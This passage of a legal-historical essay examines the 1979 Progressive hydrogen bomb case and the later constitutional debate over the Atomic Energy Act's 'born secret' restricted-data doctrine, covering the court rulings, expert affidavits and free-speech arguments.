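The first reading also makes secrecy about producing material more important, because if material is the main obstacle, that information is the most worth protecting. The centrifuge and SILEX cases both concerned such information. Khan's theft helped Pakistan produce material, and helped more than any student's published paper could have.

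## The Progressive case, 1979

Until 1979, private parties had complied or negotiated when officials asked them to keep nuclear information secret. That year the editors of *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government sued them under the 1954 Act. The magazine was a left-leaning political monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000.

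### How Howard Morland researched the article

Howard Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses, served in the air force, and worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter before he began writing and lecturing about nuclear weapons. In *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999), he recalls that he first wanted only a diagram for a slide show and a model to use as a lecture prop. He meant to label each part with the logo of the company that made it, so that audiences would see the bomb as the product of an industry. He started work before he found out that the information was secret.

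Morland read in a 1976 book by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, that the central idea behind the weapon was not yet public. He was sceptical and collected encyclopedia articles on the subject. Their explanations disagreed, but he thought some might be right. Two of the writers, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, had belonged to the original design team.

In 1978 the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. DeVolpi and colleagues give the fullest account of what followed, but they are not neutral. The four physicists, from the Argonne laboratory, reviewed a draft of the article and later gave evidence against the injunction. Morland spent six months visiting weapons plants as a reporter, which the Department of Energy arranged, interviewing officials and reading the *Congressional Record*.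 He showed diagrams to people who knew the subject, asked whether they were accurate, and used the answers to rule out possibilities. Once he asked about thirty students at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. One student's reply came close enough that the government later censored it from the public version of Morland's affidavit.

The three men had somewhat different reasons for publishing. Morland believed that disarmament would have to depend on controlling materials, and that secrecy let a few insiders dismiss everyone else's opinion. He carried a 1970 report by a Defense Department task force, which thought that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years. Day had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wanted to dispel the bomb's mystique. Knoll relied mainly on the First Amendment. All three knew about the secrecy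 clause in the Atomic Energy Act, and Morland writes that they were willing to provoke a test case.

The Argonne physicists thought Morland could have attacked secrecy with far less technical detail. One of them, George Stanford, also warned Day by telephone that an article that made the weapon seem less mysterious might prompt research nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that the weapon's mystique did not deter any government with the industry and desire to build hydrogen bombs, and only kept the American public out of the debate.

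### From the draft to the restraining order

One of the magazine's reviewers, a graduate student named Ron Siegel, gave his copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy and told them he had.

The editors then sent the article to the department themselves. It arrived on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy, according to the federal judge's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). Officials could hardly do so, because any correction would have disclosed more than the article did.

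On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors to ask them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary in charge of weapons programmes, met them and offered to help rewrite the passages that contained restricted data, about a fifth of the article, so that it could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the following day.

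The judge in Madison disqualified himself, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, without having read the article, according to Morland. Warren said from the bench that he would "think a long hard time before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. That evening a television news anchor said the article contained instructions for anyone who might like to build a hydrogen bomb in his garage.

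James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four leading newspapers to discourage them from printing the article. One asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or the article itself. "Both," he said. "Either would be sufficient." At first the *New York Times* thought a monthly magazine could tolerate a delay of a week or two. By 25 March it had concluded that the government had failed to prove its case.

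### Restricted data made from public facts

Government lawyers argued that publication would violate the Atomic Energy Act and cause the grave and immediate harm that some justices had required in the Pentagon Papers case. They relied openly on the born-secret reading. In a brief that Goodale (1979) quotes in *'Born Classified'*, they wrote that it would make no difference if some of the data were Morland's "original work product".

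The government also had to address the fact that much of the material was already in print. As Warren summarised its position, it could classify information that originated in the public domain if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. For example, if a writer collects ten published hints, discards seven as mistaken, and shows how the other three fit together, the combination is restricted data under the government's theory, even though anyone may still print each hint. A court should therefore ask what earlier disclosures had revealed in practice, as well as whether somebody had once printed or declassified a particular fact.

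This theory has some force, because picking out the right hints can be most of the work. James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, objected that all invention combines facts already in the public domain. If so, the theory has no obvious limit. Goodale thought it would immediately make every atomic invention government property and could have stopped John Aristotle Phillips's student paper. Even so, he advised against fighting the case to a final decision, because courts were reading the First Amendment less generously and were unlikely to be sympathetic in a case about a hydrogen bomb.

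The government also claimed that the article contained a core of unpublished information. In secret affidavits, the weapons consultant Jack Rosengren and his colleague William Grayson alleged that someone with access to secret design information must have given Morland a great deal of guidance. The defendants could not discuss the charge openly because the affidavits were classified. Morland replied that he had never claimed to list every person he had spoken to or every source he had read.

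DeVolpi and colleagues found nothing to justify the charge, and they point out that prosecutors never brought a case. But Morland's own account is consistent with a milder version of it. He had asked knowledgeable people, including some who worked on weapons, whether his diagrams were right. He could have learned from their reactions which published guesses to trust, even if nobody showed him a document or meant to reveal anything. The article may therefore have drawn on insider knowledge that a foreign physicist with only a library could not have obtained in the same way.

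### The case for publication

The magazine's lawyers replied that information already public fell outside the Act, and that repeating it could not injure the country. They argued that the Act did not authorise prior restraint, and that if it did, it was too vague and broad to be constitutional. They added that, in any event, the government had not overcome the presumption against such restraint.

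The defendants' best precedent on compiling public information was the Heine case of 1945, in which an appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports drawn from public sources. Judge Learned Hand wrote that condensing and rearranging information already available to a foreign government did not give that government the "advantage" the Espionage Act meant. Congress used the same word in the Atomic Energy Act, so Hand's reasoning applies there fairly well, though less well if some of the information was not already available.

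The defence also denied that the article was a manual. The article gave none of the measurements a builder would need, and the Argonne physicists estimated that a country starting from it would need to spend billions of dollars on development. Any harm would come only after a foreign government had decided to build the weapon, assembled the industry and succeeded, so it was difficult to call the harm immediate. Knoll and Day swore that they had no reason to believe anyone would use the article to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

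The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the judge to appoint independent experts to advise him. Three of the Argonne physicists supported the proposal in an affidavit, suggesting that the panel might well find that competent scientists abroad could reach Morland's conclusions from public documents and ordinary physics. The government opposed a panel, saying the main dispute was "not factual but judgmental."

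### The scientists disagree

Three cabinet secretaries and the heads of the two main weapons laboratories supported the government. In his public affidavit, Rosengren swore that no publication correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He said that reaching Morland's level of understanding would normally take substantial time and money.

The government's most influential witness was Bethe. He swore that turning the public material into Morland's text and diagrams would require "extensive analysis and creativity", and that publication would substantially hasten the development of hydrogen bombs by other nations. In a later affidavit he added that foreign scientists were more likely to notice the article in a serious magazine that had covered atomic energy before than in a daily newspaper. Bethe was also an inconvenient witness, because the defence was citing his 1950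 article on the hydrogen bomb, which the Atomic Energy Commission had censored before *Scientific American* could print it.

The defence had cited that article in an affidavit by Theodore Postol, an Argonne physicist with no experience of weapons research. Postol swore that any competent physicist who saw the diagram in Teller's encyclopedia article could reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours." Seven other physicists backed him, but their statements were so alike that they count for less than seven independent opinions. Ray Kidder's support was worth more because he was a senior weapons physicist at Livermore who had once had extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs. He called Rosengren's statements misleading and partly wrong.

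Some witnesses did not fully support either side. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist who had worked out one of the disputed ideas for himself in 1973, wrote that the article was far from enough to let a country build a bomb, but he thought it could shorten the time needed. The Argonne physicists admitted that the draft contained a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them, though none of them had ever tried to work out how to build such a weapon.

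In May, Kidder wrote privately to Bethe that a foreign study group searching systematically was certain to find the relevant published articles and deduce the secret by comparing them. Bethe replied that Kidder had correctly identified the source of their dispute, which was whether one considered the articles "independently, or collected together."

Put that way, Kidder has the better argument, since a foreign weapons team would start by collecting articles. Bethe's remaining point is that published accounts contradicted each other, so a team would need some reason to trust one of them. The Secretary of Energy could give it a much stronger reason than a freelance writer with little scientific training could. In a then-secret memorandum, government lawyers admitted that bringing the suit had confirmed that the disputed information was "in fact essentially correct".

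Officials also made smaller mistakes. They removed page references from the public version of one Postol affidavit but left the same references in a list attached to another. Anyone who compared the two could see which pages the government considered sensitive.

### Judge Warren's opinion

Warren ruled on 26 March after reading the affidavits and hearing the lawyers, but without cross-examination of the experts. He declined to appoint a panel because he thought it would only add to the opinions on each side.

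He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm. As DeVolpi and colleagues observe, he largely adopted Rosengren's words. His finding that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than any earlier publication also closely follows an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, in the magazine's May issue.

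Warren agreed with the defence that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work needs a large industry and many able scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation move faster by steering it away from approaches that would fail. He mentioned the French physicists of the late 1930s, who had not fully accounted for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. Their mistake seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year.

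The example is a fair answer to Postol, who had read Morland's draft before he swore that its conclusions were easy to reach. Warren was less persuasive when he cited G. I. Taylor, a British scientist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren took this as proof that assembling public information requires skill, but it also shows that a skilled foreigner can do it.

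#### The Pentagon Papers and the statute

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers were a historical study of events three to twenty years old. The government had offered no cogent reason to suppress them apart from possible embarrassment. The Progressive case also involved a specific statute, which he called the most vital difference.

Warren was wrong to suggest that the government had warned only of embarrassment in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. Justices Stewart and White accepted at least some of its warnings of harm but still voted for the newspapers. The statute distinguishes the two cases much better, but Warren did not rest the injunction on it alone. He concluded that the likely harm would have justified an order even if Congress had not authorised one.

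The Act punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" restricted data. Before the ruling, Goodale argued that these words did not cover publishing, because the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case and Justice Douglas had refused to read "communicates" in the Espionage Act that way. Warren held that they did. He was probably right, since the Atomic Energy Act also uses the word "discloses", and a magazine that prints a secret discloses it.

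#### What the editors had reason to believe

To get an injunction under the Act, the government also had to show that the editors had "reason to believe" the data would be used against the United States or for a foreign nation's benefit. The government said in its complaint that officials had given the editors this reason by telling them that the article contained restricted data.

Warren found that the editors had reason to believe the data would injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. He said he reached this view by studying the documents, but he did not explain how much it depended on the officials' warnings. If a warning is enough, the department can meet the Act's state-of-mind requirement for any author by sending a letter, and the Act's main protection for outsiders is very weak.

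Warren's finding is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the statute, which applies only if the author has reason to believe that someone "will" use the data. In his more detailed findings, Warren wrote that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation and "could" reduce the time it needed. A foreign government would still have to decide to build the weapon, and the editors had little basis for predicting whether it would.

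#### The disparity of risk

Warren also loosened the constitutional test. Stewart had required that damage would "surely" follow from disclosure. Warren's conclusions of law cited Stewart but referred to the "likelihood" of direct, immediate and irreparable injury. The New York Times Company and other newspapers pointed out the change in a brief to the appeals court.

The judge decided the case by comparing the two possible errors. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but people can overthrow dictators, repeal bad laws and correct a judge's mistakes. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated the technical passages like wartime troop movements, which *Near v. Minnesota* had allowed the government to keep out of print.

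Stewart's test depends on how certain the damage is. Warren in effect multiplied the chance of the damage by its size, so that a small chance of nuclear war could outweigh a certain loss of free speech. People reason this way when they insure a house, and it is not foolish to do the same with hydrogen bombs. But a judge who does so needs to estimate, at least roughly, how much publication would add to the danger and how likely an injunction is to keep the information from a government that wants it. Warren estimated neither. An injunction that keeps nothing secret restricts speech for no benefit, however terrible the weapon. His reasoning also isn't limited to nuclear weapons, because a government lawyer can describe a catastrophe that might follow from many kinds of research.

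Warren admitted that the affidavits forced him to conclude that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" about the issues. If the judge was left with that impression, it is hard to see how the government can have proved that publication was sure to cause damage.

He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Gerald Marsh, one of the Argonne physicists, broadly agreed but denied that the article contained such details. The editors' lawyers later argued, more fundamentally, that the First Amendment bars a judge from deciding what the press needs to print.

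#### The offer of mediation

Warren was reluctant to issue a preliminary injunction, which he believed would be the first of its kind against a publication in American history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged him to let the parties settle out of court, warning that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren therefore offered the parties a panel of five mediators, made up of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. He gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued the injunction the same day.

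### Is technical information protected speech?

The magazine appealed. In August 1979 the government told the appeals court for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. Its lawyers argued that such data are not an "essential part of any exposition of ideas" and have no "social value as a step to truth", phrases taken from a 1942 Supreme Court decision about insults likely to start a fight.

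If the court had accepted this claim, the government would no longer have had to meet Stewart's test for technical writing or show that a particular article was dangerous. The comparison with insults is poor because an insult can start a fight without telling anyone anything, whereas technical data are often the evidence for an idea. Congress had written in the 1946 Act that scientific progress depended on spreading "scientific and technical information".

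The defendants replied that no precedent supported the exemption, and that voters and scientists need technical facts to argue about public questions. The *Chicago Tribune*, a conservative paper, found the government's position particularly disturbing at a time when technical disputes so often affect people's lives and safety. The government's position would have been easier to defend if it had relied only on the narrower argument it also made in court, that its interest in suppressing nuclear weapon designs far outweighed any interest in publishing them. That argument would leave most technical writing protected.

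### How the case collapsed

By then the government's factual case had weakened. Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, had found a secret 1956 Livermore report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. A 1958 Livermore report had also been publicly available there, and the government conceded that this second report revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

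Marsh swore that the 1956 report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and went far beyond it. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, agreed that the report was very sensitive. The government maintained that the article explained some concepts more clearly, but a foreign reader would have had much better reason to trust the report because it was official. DeVolpi recalled that foreign scientists had attended a meeting in the building where the report was kept and could have walked downstairs and copied it.

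The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. On 15 June he refused, ruling that an accidental declassification had not put the reports into the public domain. He explained in a secret appendix that when he issued the injunction, he had found public information on possibly two of the three concepts, so the order depended mainly on the third. He added that only Morland had given a comprehensive and accurate analysis of all three. Warren may have been right about the reports' legal status, but it did not affect what a visitor to the library could learn from them.

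Meanwhile, the Argonne physicists had written to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They complained that government witnesses had publicly confirmed that Morland's account was essentially correct, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. Glenn's staff sent the letter for comment to the Department of Energy, which classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, defied a government order and printed the letter.

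The last blow to the government's case came from Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He sent entries to the Department of Energy, and the first entry the department classified would win. In August he described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had not seen Morland's article and wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent people who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

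The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, but other newspapers had copies. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it would print parts of the letter and dared officials to stop it. The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter first, on 16 September. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day, saying the letter had given the secret away.

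Three appeals judges had heard argument only days before. The timing helped the government avoid a ruling that might have rejected the born-secret reading. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, published by The Progressive that November, complained that the Justice Department was trying to have the case declared moot and to keep some court papers permanently secret. The magazine wanted the judges to decide the issues, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without an opinion on them.

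*The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in its November issue. A month later, Morland published corrections that drew on Hansen's letter and the 1956 report, so the lawsuit had helped make his account more accurate.

The government considered criminal charges. Officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets for the hydrogen bomb stories, and the Justice Department opened an inquiry. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for alleged violations of the Act or of the court orders in the newspaper and magazine cases.

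### The legal result

The editors eventually published every word, and Morland writes that freedom of the press prevailed. But the restraint had lasted more than six months, the longest on a publication in American history according to DeVolpi and colleagues, and no judge ever ruled it unlawful.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, takes nearly the opposite view, that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later classification decisions. Government lawyers can cite it, and it is the only opinion in which a judge has applied the Act to stop a publisher. But other judges need not follow a trial court's preliminary ruling, particularly one that relied on untested affidavits and was never reviewed on appeal.

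The case showed only that the government was willing to use the Act against a publisher, and that one federal judge would grant an injunction. Warren did not discuss whether Congress had meant the Act to cover private people, though he assumed in his order that it had. He also did not decide whether a statute can lower the constitutional standard for a prior restraint, because he thought the government had met the full standard. The appeals judges never ruled on the theory of assembled facts or on the claim that the First Amendment does not protect technical data. Congressional subcommittees held hearings on the case, but Congress left the born-secret language in the Act.

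### Did publication do any harm?

The government's witnesses had predicted that more countries would acquire hydrogen bombs, or acquire them sooner. In a later revision of his essay, Morland pointed out that the same five countries were still the only ones acknowledged to have them. The record is now less clear, because India claimed to have tested a thermonuclear device in 1998 and North Korea announced hydrogen bomb tests in 2016 and 2017, though outside experts have disputed some of these claims. There is no public evidence that either country relied on Morland's article.

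Freeman Dyson, who had taught Phillips at Princeton, at first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article. He changed his mind in his 1984 book *Weapons and Hope*, where he argued that publication had taken the mystery and scientific glory out of weapon design, so first-rate scientists would no longer compete at it. He suspected a connection with the spread of nuclear weapons, which had stopped at about the same time. His argument relied on little more than that timing, and it is much weaker now that Pakistan and North Korea have both tested nuclear weapons.

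The lack of visible harm is reassuring, but it does not prove Bethe wrong. A government that saved a year by reading the article would have no reason to say so. It is also impossible to separate the article's effect from the effects of Hansen's letter and the Livermore reports, which had been on open shelves for several years.

Later events suggest that governments seeking a bomb can find more useful help elsewhere. A speaker at a 2004 conference on the case, whose remarks appear in the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, said that the problem had become containing information about the bomb. It had just emerged that Libya had bought a workable bomb design from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, which offered engineering drawings and equipment together.

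## Legal argument over the doctrine since 1979

The *Progressive* case ended before any appeals court ruled on the born-secret reading, and the government is not known to have brought another suit like it. Lawyers have therefore had to argue by analogy to decisions about spies, terrorist groups and rules for roadside signs. Whether the rule is constitutional may depend on what the government does and to whom, though lawyers often treat it as a single question. The government might be able to punish an author after publication even if it could not stop publication in advance. It might be able to do both to a former weapons scientist but neither to a student who never had access to a secret.

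### The case for the rule

The best defence of the rule begins with its narrow scope. Congress restricted only information about nuclear weapons, the materials for them and the energy those materials yield. It acted by statute, fearing the destruction of cities, and made disclosure by an outsider a crime only if the person had a guilty state of mind. Officials can release any information that poses no undue risk. The rule also does not forbid any opinion, since an author can argue for abolishing nuclear weapons or building more of them without explaining how they work.

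Law professor Eugene Volokh makes a more careful version of the argument in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He studied speech that helps some readers commit crimes, from chemistry textbooks to news reports that name a witness. He would protect most of it, even if that led to a few extra murders a year, because he thinks free speech is worth some risk. But he would make an exception for information that could help someone kill tens of thousands of people in one incident, such as how to build a nuclear or biological weapon. Under this exception, the government could forbid publication even by people who had never signed a secrecy agreement.

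Volokh's reasoning also applies to Justice Stewart's requirement that the damage be immediate. Courts require imminence before they let the government punish someone for urging a crime, because delay gives listeners time to cool down and opponents time to answer. But instructions appeal to people who plan ahead, and a bomb design is just as dangerous if it is published months before the attack. Volokh would not ask judges to estimate how likely someone is to use the information, because he thinks nobody can make that estimate usefully.

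Volokh concedes that people could not properly debate whether to restrict laboratory equipment if nobody could explain how a terrorist would use it. He also concedes that secrecy might hinder researchers working on defences more than it hindered attackers. He calls his support for the exception somewhat tentative, and he doubts that Morland's article was dangerous enough to qualify, for much the same reasons that the magazine's defenders gave in 1979.

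The exception is also much narrower than restricted data. The Act covers information about using nuclear material to produce energy, and a design for a more efficient reactor does not put tens of thousands of lives at risk. A judge who accepted Volokh's whole argument could uphold the rule for a workable weapon design and refuse to apply it to most restricted data. The government's power to release harmless material does not solve this problem, because the author has to wait for an official to use it, and the Act sets no deadline.

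Having a statute helps the government less than Judge Warren supposed. A statute is evidence that elected legislators considered the danger, which may persuade a court to defer to them. But the First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", so a statute alone cannot establish that a restriction on publication is constitutional.

### The author's state of mind

Defenders of the Act rely heavily on *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, who ran the Soviet travel agency's office in Los Angeles, had paid an employee of naval intelligence for the contents of its reports on Japanese activities. He argued that the Espionage Act's phrase "national defense" was too vague for people to know what was illegal. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that the phrase was definite enough because prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant intended, or had reason to believe, that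 the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which required bad faith. Congress used almost the same words in the Atomic Energy Act, so the government can argue that *Gorin* settles the vagueness objection to that Act too.

Gorin had bought the government's own secrets, and his bad faith was easy to see. His challenge concerned fair warning, and the Court did not consider what the First Amendment requires when someone publishes independent work. The Court observed that a person who passes on reports the government has already published would probably have no reasonable intent to help a foreign power. According to Kirkus Reviews, the defence argued similarly in 1979 that Morland could not fairly have had "reason to believe" in any harm if all his material was public.

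The phrase "reason to believe" may also now be too weak to support a conviction, if it means only that a sensible person would have foreseen the harm. Goodale assumed in 1979 that the government might easily prove the required state of mind, even against a student such as John Aristotle Phillips. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk. The First Amendment does not protect threats, so it would be odd to require less for a physics article. A court could uphold the Act by reading *Gorin*'s requirement of bad faith into it, but proof that the department had sent a warning letter would then not be enough to convict.

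Appeals court judges divided over the speaker's state of mind in *United States v. Arthur*. The defendant, who sold manuals and training in weapons and tactics, taught an informant to use explosives against federal agents after the informant said he expected them to return to his house. The statute forbids teaching anyone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the learner intends a federal crime of violence. The Fourth Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in December 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025). The majority saw little difference between giving a bomb to a known would-be killer and teaching him to make one, and held that such teaching is part of the crime and therefore unprotected.

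Judge Roger Gregory dissented because the statute punishes a speaker for what a listener intends. He imagined a professor who is about to lecture on the physics of combustion and receives a letter from someone planning to misuse the lecture. If the professor goes ahead, a prosecutor might be able to prove that the professor knew of the plan. Gregory thought careful speakers would say less in response.

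The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would help the government much more against a physicist who privately advises someone known to be working on a bomb for an attack than against a magazine. The majority read the ban as covering instruction to a particular person whose plans the speaker already knows, and suggested that a companion provision better fit information released to the public. That provision requires the speaker to intend that someone use the information for a violent crime. Congress passed both provisions in 1999. It therefore required a criminal purpose for general publication about weapons of mass destruction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act requires only "reason to believe." *The Progressive*'s editors would have been safe under the newer law.

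### Private thought and public facts

The most striking objection to the born-secret reading is that it makes a person's own thoughts government secrets. The usual reply is that the Act punishes communication, not thought. That is true, but scientists test their ideas by showing them to other people, so a result they must keep to themselves loses most of its value. Quist quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer, who observed that the words "born classified" give his profession "unanswerable authority".

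Howard Morland's experience shows how hard it is for an outsider to answer the government's case. He and his editors chose not to seek security clearances, so they could not see the secret filings that their own lawyers had read. In a talk published in the *Cardozo Law Review*, Morland (2005) recalls that he learned which three concepts were at the core of the case only in September 1979, after the government had dropped it. Until then, he could not have removed them from his article even if he had wanted to. In an essay in the same issue, he compares the doctrine to a permanent gag order on a whole field of ideas.

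The government can reply that an unsure author need only submit the manuscript for review. That may be a tolerable burden for someone with a commercial process to protect, but it comes close to licensing when the author is a journalist writing about the department that does the reviewing.

Critics also object that nobody has to find any likelihood of harm before information becomes restricted data. Congress did set a threshold in 1980, when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect unclassified details of security at nuclear plants. According to Quist, the first version covered disclosures that "could have" a significant adverse effect, but the conference committee worried that this wording would let officials withhold information without showing even the slightest probability of harm. The committee also rejected "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds, and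 settled on "could reasonably be expected to have". The definition of restricted data contains no such threshold. Officials must find that the risk is not undue before they release anything, so information stays secret when they are unsure.

The government would answer that the test of harm comes later, when a prosecutor has to prove the author's state of mind. But that test is loose, because any advantage to any foreign nation satisfies it.

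The objection about public facts is stronger still. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), which Gregory cited in his dissent, the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name after the police released it by mistake. If a state may punish a newspaper at all for publishing true information it obtained lawfully, it may do so only through a narrowly drawn law that serves an interest of the highest order. Preventing nuclear war is plainly such an interest, but it is hard to show that punishing one more publication serves it. Gregory reasoned that a ban on repeating public facts burdens the speaker but leaves the listener free to find them elsewhere. Volokh likewise thinks that one more copy of a widely available text gives a criminal little help.

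Neither argument fully answers the government's theory that an author can create a new danger by assembling scattered facts. If the assembly takes unusual skill, the listener could not easily find the result elsewhere. The theory would be much easier to accept if the government had to prove that the skill was unusual, preferably to experts it had not chosen. In *Bomb Plans on the Internet*, Breslin (2004) goes further than most critics and argues from core free speech principles that even bomb designs deserve broad protection.

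### Subject matter and deference

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a church challenged an Arizona town's sign code, which let political signs stay up far longer than signs directing people to the church's services. The Supreme Court held that a law that singles out a subject is based on content, even if the officials who wrote it had no hostile motive. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Court relaxed *Reed* somewhat in 2022, in another case about signs, but it kept the rule about singling out a subject.

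Congress defined restricted data by subject, so *Reed* applies to it fairly directly, even though that case concerned church signs. The Act could still survive. No judge is likely to doubt that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is a compelling interest, so the main dispute would be over whether the Act is narrowly tailored to that interest. The government would have to explain why Congress needed to cover energy as well as weapons, and why the Act has no exception for facts already available in public libraries. It could point to the department's regulations, which presume that basic physics and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified, but the department wrote those regulations and can change them.

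The government might try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that technical instructions are closer to tools than to speech, as it also argued about computer code. Volokh thinks winning this way would be dangerous, because if instructions are not speech, or if scientific speech deserves less protection than political speech, officials could restrict far less harmful material on the same grounds. He would rather have judges admit that they are restricting speech and justify the restriction by the extraordinary size of the harm.

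The government's most useful modern precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The United States had designated the groups as terrorist organisations, and Congress had made it a crime to give such organisations training or expert advice. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the ban as applied to this peaceful teaching. It accepted the government's judgment that any help could free a group's resources for violence, and said that officials making such predictions often cannot offer hard evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court again deferred to official predictions when it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. It applied a less demanding test in that case, however, because it found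 the law content-neutral.

Judges who accept the government's predictions about the danger of teaching a group to petition the United Nations would probably also accept its weapons physicists' predictions about the danger of publishing bomb designs. But the *Holder* majority stressed that the statute covered only work done for a foreign group or in coordination with it, and expressly declined to suggest that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists. *Holder* would therefore help the government prosecute an engineer who advises a foreign weapons programme, but it changes little for someone in the position Morland was in in 1979, when he was working for a magazine in Wisconsin.

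### Injunctions, prosecutions and outsiders

An injunction against publication is the hardest of these powers to defend in principle, but it may be the easiest to obtain for a few weeks, because a judge who hears that an article might lead to a nuclear attack has every reason to halt it while the lawyers argue. Keeping the order in force is harder. Goodale recounts that the lawyers for the *New York Times* argued in the Pentagon Papers case that an injunction required a direct chain from publication to disaster and a probability close to certainty. A complete, workable weapon design that had never been public might come close enough to that standard for most judges, but an essay assembled from encyclopedias probably would not, at least once independent experts had testified.

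Volokh expects judges to allow restrictions on truly catastrophic information, as Warren did. He also shows that such restrictions may achieve little, because a court order issued after the first upload restrains almost nobody except the author. An order against the publisher of a manual for contract killers would once have made the book hard to find, but after a lawsuit drove it off the market, opponents of censorship posted free copies online.

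Punishment after publication is easier to defend legally than an injunction beforehand. Justice White said in 1971 that he would uphold convictions on facts too weak for an injunction, and the government would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Courts would almost certainly uphold the conviction of a former weapons designer who sold a secret, and very probably that of an outsider who knowingly gave a design to a hostile government. If an outsider published openly to argue about policy, the result would depend on whether the court required proof of bad faith. Few juries would find bad faith in an editor who had sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy for checking.

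Volokh sees little reason to distinguish between penalties for speech. He argues that speech that deserves protection from prison also deserves it from ruinous damages, and that an author who defies an injunction can go to prison anyway.

The government's claim over people who never had access to its secrets is the least certain. Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2015), called this claim the "most egregious incursion" of the Atomic Energy Act into the public sphere. The closest modern decision came in 2006, in the prosecution of two lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, for passing on defence secrets that officials had told them. The trial judge held that Congress could punish people outside the government for such disclosures, but he required prosecutors to prove more about the defendants' state of mind, and they dropped the case in 2009. The secrets in that case came from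 the government, unlike a result that a physicist works out alone.

A cautious judge might avoid the constitutional question. Courts prefer to read a statute in a way that does not raise serious doubts about its validity, if the words allow it. Mary Cheh's 1980 study would support a narrow reading, because she found almost no evidence that Congress meant to control privately developed information. But the statute's definition covers "all data", which is about as broad as English permits. It would be easier to leave the definition alone and hold that an author cannot have the required "reason to believe" when competent foreign scientists could find or deduce the same facts. That would let most outsiders publish without the court ruling on the born-secret reading. It would not protect an outsider who discovered something both new and dangerous, and I would be surprised if a court let that person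 publish.

### Why the question is still open

A court can rule on the doctrine only if the government acts, the author refuses to give way, and the dispute lasts until judgment. Morland's editors promised him that they would fight to the Supreme Court and defy it if they lost. He signed on thinking of John Scopes, a childhood hero who had been tried in Tennessee for teaching evolution. The government withdrew its case before it could reach the Supreme Court.

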